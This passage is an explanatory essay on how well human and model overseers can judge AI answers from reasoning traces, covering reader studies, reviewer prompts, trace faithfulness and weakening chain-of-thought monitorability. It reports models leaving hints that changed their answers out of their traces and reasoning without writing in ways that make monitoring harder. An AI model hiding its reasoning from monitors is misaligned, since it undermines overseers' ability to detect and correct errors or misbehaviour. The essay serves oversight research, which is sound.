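odds after reading = (0.60/0.40) × (0.95/0.85) = 1.68

That raises the probability from 60% to 63%. To justify 90%, the ratio would have to be 6, so the model could write confident traces for at most about 16% of its wrong answers.

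A hesitant trace is much more informative. The model writes one for 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and the probability that the answer is right falls from 60% to 33%. But only 9% of the model's traces are hesitant, and the overseer learns almost nothing from the rest.

These rates are invented, and real ones will differ between models and subjects. Anyone with a set of marked answers can measure them by counting. A trace can be long, clear and well organized without changing either rate, and readers may still find it persuasive.

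### People who read short explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with bare probabilities. University students solved ten visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern, and saw an AI's answer to each. The researchers had picked the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group also read a short explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another group saw the probability that DCNet, a small network built for these puzzles, gave to each option.

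When the AI was wrong, the students who read explanations rejected its answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for those who saw probabilities. Each group had 20 students. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, a test across all four kinds of AI support gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the gap is large but could still be due to chance. The two groups were also correcting different systems' mistakes, and Claude's may have been harder to spot.

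Explanations did best on a verbal task. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5.

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
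| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were more accurate than ChatGPT-5 itself, which was right on 60% of these questions. They were also more accurate than each of the other three groups of students, by a statistically significant margin. The paper prints the same test result for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two is presumably a copying error. Even with the best kind of help, the students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

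Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader of an LSAT question also has all the premises on the page and can check each step against them. The probabilities were less useful on LSAT questions because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. But the two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

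An earlier experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. The students attempted a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation (text in one half of the session, a heatmap of the image in the other). Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence stayed about the same. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The rise in confidence is small, but longer thinking can have the same effect on a model, making it more confident without making it more accurate.

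An AI's answer can make people much more certain even when it comes without reasoning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong.

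In the experiment that also measured confidence, people without the AI declined 17% of the questions and got 28% right. People who could consult it declined 1% and got 10% right, yet their average confidence was 75.9, versus 29.6 for those without it. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately. In two later experiments with more prominent payments, people with AI advice declined 7% to 8% of the questions, while those without it declined around 40%. Whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested made little difference.

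This evidence is about AI advice in general, not reasoning traces. Because the advice was deliberately wrong, the evidence can't show whether people are better off with AI overall. But it suggests that an overseer who has seen the answer may be too sure of it before reading the reasoning.

### People who read real traces

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how actual reasoning traces affect readers, which they describe as largely unstudied. They used problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school and knew enough science to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

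Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and another saw R1's full trace as well. The other three groups saw a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, which gives the likelihood ratio of a reader's approval.

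| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so the trace helped them tell the two apart. It helped only a little, as about 60% of their judgments were right, where guessing would give 50%. These figures don't fit well with the claim in the paper's abstract that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are right.

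The description fits one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against were the only form of help that substantially lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. But each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance.

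Whether readers found a trace helpful was a poor guide to whether they should trust the answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, and 35.6% of the others. Yet the paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with traces rated helpful were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. An unhelpful trace was therefore a slight warning sign, and readers overreacted to it. Some may also have rated a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

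Readers' preferences can mislead designers as well. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted one error in some of the examples. People preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a series of subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to verify. The examples were short, averaging fewer than four steps, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens.

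### Which errors do readers notice?

Readers notice errors stated in the reasoning far more often than omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in an image and its caption was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest in one of three ways.

| | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
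|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step removed | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About six in ten readers missed a removed step. Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task, and the models also caught contradictions and inventions much more reliably than omissions. Omissions were the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models, so human and AI overseers are both worst at spotting the error they will meet most often.

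The researchers also varied the wording and found that when it included confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that a reader would report an error were about 39% lower than with neutral wording. Confident phrases had no clear effect on how much readers said they trusted the system. The estimate includes reasoning with no added error, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The effect is still a problem for anyone reading long traces if the model's wording becomes more confident as it goes on.

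Readers who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues think that agreement makes people less critical, but finding an error could also have led readers to disagree. Moral questions are also an unusual test, because readers have their own opinions and often can't check the answer.

These people were all reading a few sentences about a single question, but the same problem can arise with longer work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent writing code. They were confident in the result but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular mistake.

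### When the reader is another model

Companies can't have people read every trace, so they often give the job to a model. The most relevant experiment comes from Mei and colleagues, who had a fresh copy of each model review the original's work. The copy received the question, the reasoning and the answer in a new session, and stated how confident it was that the answer was right. It wasn't allowed to change the answer. The researchers tried three instructions:

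- a neutral request to reason about uncertainty, with the original confidence shown
- a request to find flaws in the reasoning, with the original confidence shown
- the same request to find flaws, with the original confidence hidden

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini were tested on graduate-level science (GPQA), StrategyQA and the hard factual questions in SimpleQA. With the neutral review request, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly, and the reviewers gave more answers a confidence of 85% or above. A second look can therefore raise confidence without adding evidence, as can repeating the same argument within a single long trace.

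The requests to find flaws usually worked better. They lowered average ECE on all three sets of questions, most of all on SimpleQA, unless the original confidence was hidden on StrategyQA, where ECE rose slightly. The models already did well on StrategyQA, so a harsh review may have made them too doubtful.

Claude's calibration got worse, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled, and almost every level below 80% became less common. Before the review, Mei and colleagues had found Claude to be the best calibrated of the models. They suggest that the cause may lie in details of how Claude works that Anthropic doesn't publish, so the result remains unexplained. A company can't assume that a review prompt that makes one model more careful will do the same for another.

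ECE can also fall without the reviewers identifying which answers are wrong. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time. A reviewer that understands none of the reasoning and takes 15 points off every answer cuts ECE from 0.20 to 0.05 but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Mei and colleagues didn't report a ranking measure such as AUROC. They say that critical review let DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini identify flaws and hallucinations, which may be true, but lowering confidence across the board would produce similar figures.

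The evidence is clearer for trained reviewers, since the judge that Damani and colleagues trained learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones. Podolak and Verma's reader model also predicted mistakes fairly well. An untrained copy may have learned the same false fact as the original and so miss the error. Traces in which a model justifies its own conduct can also convince model readers that nothing is wrong.

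### What can a trace leave out?

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this with planted hints, a method Turpin and colleagues had used on older models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. An overseer reading the other traces would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that led to it.

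A reasoning trace can be faithful to the model's computation and still contain false claims. gpt-oss-20b may well have settled on 2005 for John Mylopoulos because of the CV line it had invented, in which case its trace faithfully recorded a bad reason. A faithful trace may also be too long or obscure for anyone to use. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate links, one from the model's computation to the trace and the other from the trace to its reader, and either can fail while the other holds.

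The second idea, monitorability, covers more than traces. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Most research on monitorability concerns misbehaviour, such as an agent taking unauthorized actions. Judging whether an answer is right is a somewhat different problem, because a model can make an honest mistake that is visible in its reasoning. But overseers checking for either problem need the important reasoning to be in the text.

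It is becoming less certain that reading the reasoning helps an overseer judge how far to trust an answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

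One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, not measurements of how long the models took.

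A model that can work without writing produces traces that are harder to interpret, though it may still write out its steps when it is free to. With an older model, an overseer could assume that a hard problem needed visible working, so a short trace with no working was suspicious. GPT-6 Astra might write a short trace because it guessed, or because it solved the problem without writing the steps. It could also consider and reject several alternatives without mentioning them, so a trace that expresses no doubt would be weaker evidence that the model had none.

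OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at the causes by tracking how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their traces contain. Models that predict text better in the first stage of training also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. Neither measure is the same as monitorability, and the researchers call both imperfect, but they still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with better unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading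 developers to publish their figures.

The outlook was better in March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over their traces. This was reassuring because a model that can't easily keep something out of its trace is more likely to reveal it.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards the model when its trace is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less useful, for example because training had compressed them. In ordinary models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

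This kind of training may be less helpful for judging whether an answer is right. A trace that ends "so it's 2005" makes it almost certain that the model will answer 2005, but it gives no information about when Mylopoulos became a Fellow.

### What can a reader find in a trace?

Traces are still worth reading because they contain information that the final answer leaves out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025) recommended that developers invest in reading traces alongside other safety methods, even though it misses some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does. They also warned that this method might be fragile, and the recent results suggest that they were right.

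The answer alone gives a reader no reason to doubt 2005, but the Mylopoulos trace does. In it, the model considers other years, writes "maybe", and refers to a CV it had no way to look up. These signs don't prove that 2005 is wrong, but together they suggest that the model was guessing.

Experiments described earlier support this more generally. Kirichenko and colleagues found that traces often contained doubts that the final answer left out. R1-Distill could not state its confidence accurately without the alternatives it had abandoned. Subhnil and colleagues could predict fairly well whether an answer was right from simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked.

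Doubt in the reasoning doesn't mean the same thing in every model, though, and in some it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Where the doubt appears isn't much help either, since phrases such as "wait" are about as common after the commitment point as before it. An overseer has to learn how well doubt predicts a wrong answer in each particular model.

An overseer can also look for false statements in the reasoning, which can often be checked directly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces by web search, those containing a false fact led to a right answer much less often than the others. Some of that gap probably exists because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. This matters for deciding how to improve the model, but for an overseer judging an answer, a false fact in the trace is a reason to trust it less whatever the cause.

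Some people read this way without training. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with the help of an AI system that showed them evidence and explanations. Some compared the explanations with the evidence to find the system's mistakes, and one wrote that reading the explanations could reveal "errors in the AI's logic". They could do this because they had the evidence in front of them, as the LSAT students did, whereas a reader with only the trace has to find it.

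### Practices for overseers

An overseer should form a view of the answer before reading the reasoning. Researchers have tested this with AI recommendations and explanations, but applying it to long reasoning traces is an inference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. This happened with both physicians and laypeople, and the effect was particularly strong in physicians who saw a language model's explanation first.

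The puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues fit this. When students disagreed with the AI, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. People with a firm prior view are therefore less likely to adopt the AI's answer, which helps only if their view is reasonably good. An overseer who knows nothing about the subject can at least write down how often the model has been right on similar questions. In the opening example that figure was 60%, and it mattered far more than the confident trace.

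Some direct evidence supports asking for the case against the answer. Readers in the study by Palod and colleagues accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, and two of the three models that Mei and colleagues tested were better calibrated when told to look for flaws. Neither result is strong, because the first comes from small groups and the third model in the second study, Claude, became worse calibrated. Hiding the model's stated confidence from the reviewer is easy and seems sensible, but it helped on harder questions and slightly hurt on easier ones.

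There is better evidence for checking claims against sources outside the trace. In Gemini's traces, false facts predicted wrong answers. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

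Overseers should start with the claim the answer depends on most, though this is an inference. For Mylopoulos, that would be the line from the CV, and an overseer who looked for the CV would probably have found either the right year or no such line. The coding study also supports this, since its participants ran checks but chose ones that couldn't expose the defects. Because readers so often miss omissions, it also makes sense to list what a sound argument would need before reading the trace, although no experiment here has tested such a list.

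Sampling again is a well-tested way to gather evidence about an answer, but its value varies a lot. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and a fresh sample repeats a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. The probability that the answer is right rises to 71% if the new sample agrees and falls to 38% if it disagrees. Both changes are more useful than the rise to 63% from a confident trace. But if the model repeats its wrong answers 75% of the time, agreement raises the probability only to 62%. Many models repeat their mistakes this consistently on some subjects, so an overseer also needs to check agreement against known answers.

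The new sample should come from a session that doesn't contain the first trace. This is an inference from experiments on answer probability, in which a model that could see its earlier answer became almost certain of it. A sample from a different model may help more if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

Organizations that review many answers can also measure how reliable their overseers' judgments are by mixing in questions with known answers. They would record how often reviewers approve right answers and wrong ones, first after seeing the answer alone and again after reading the trace. Palod and colleagues collected almost exactly these figures, though from separate groups of people. If reading the trace raises both approval rates by the same proportion, it has made reviewers more trusting, but their approval is no stronger as evidence that an answer is right.
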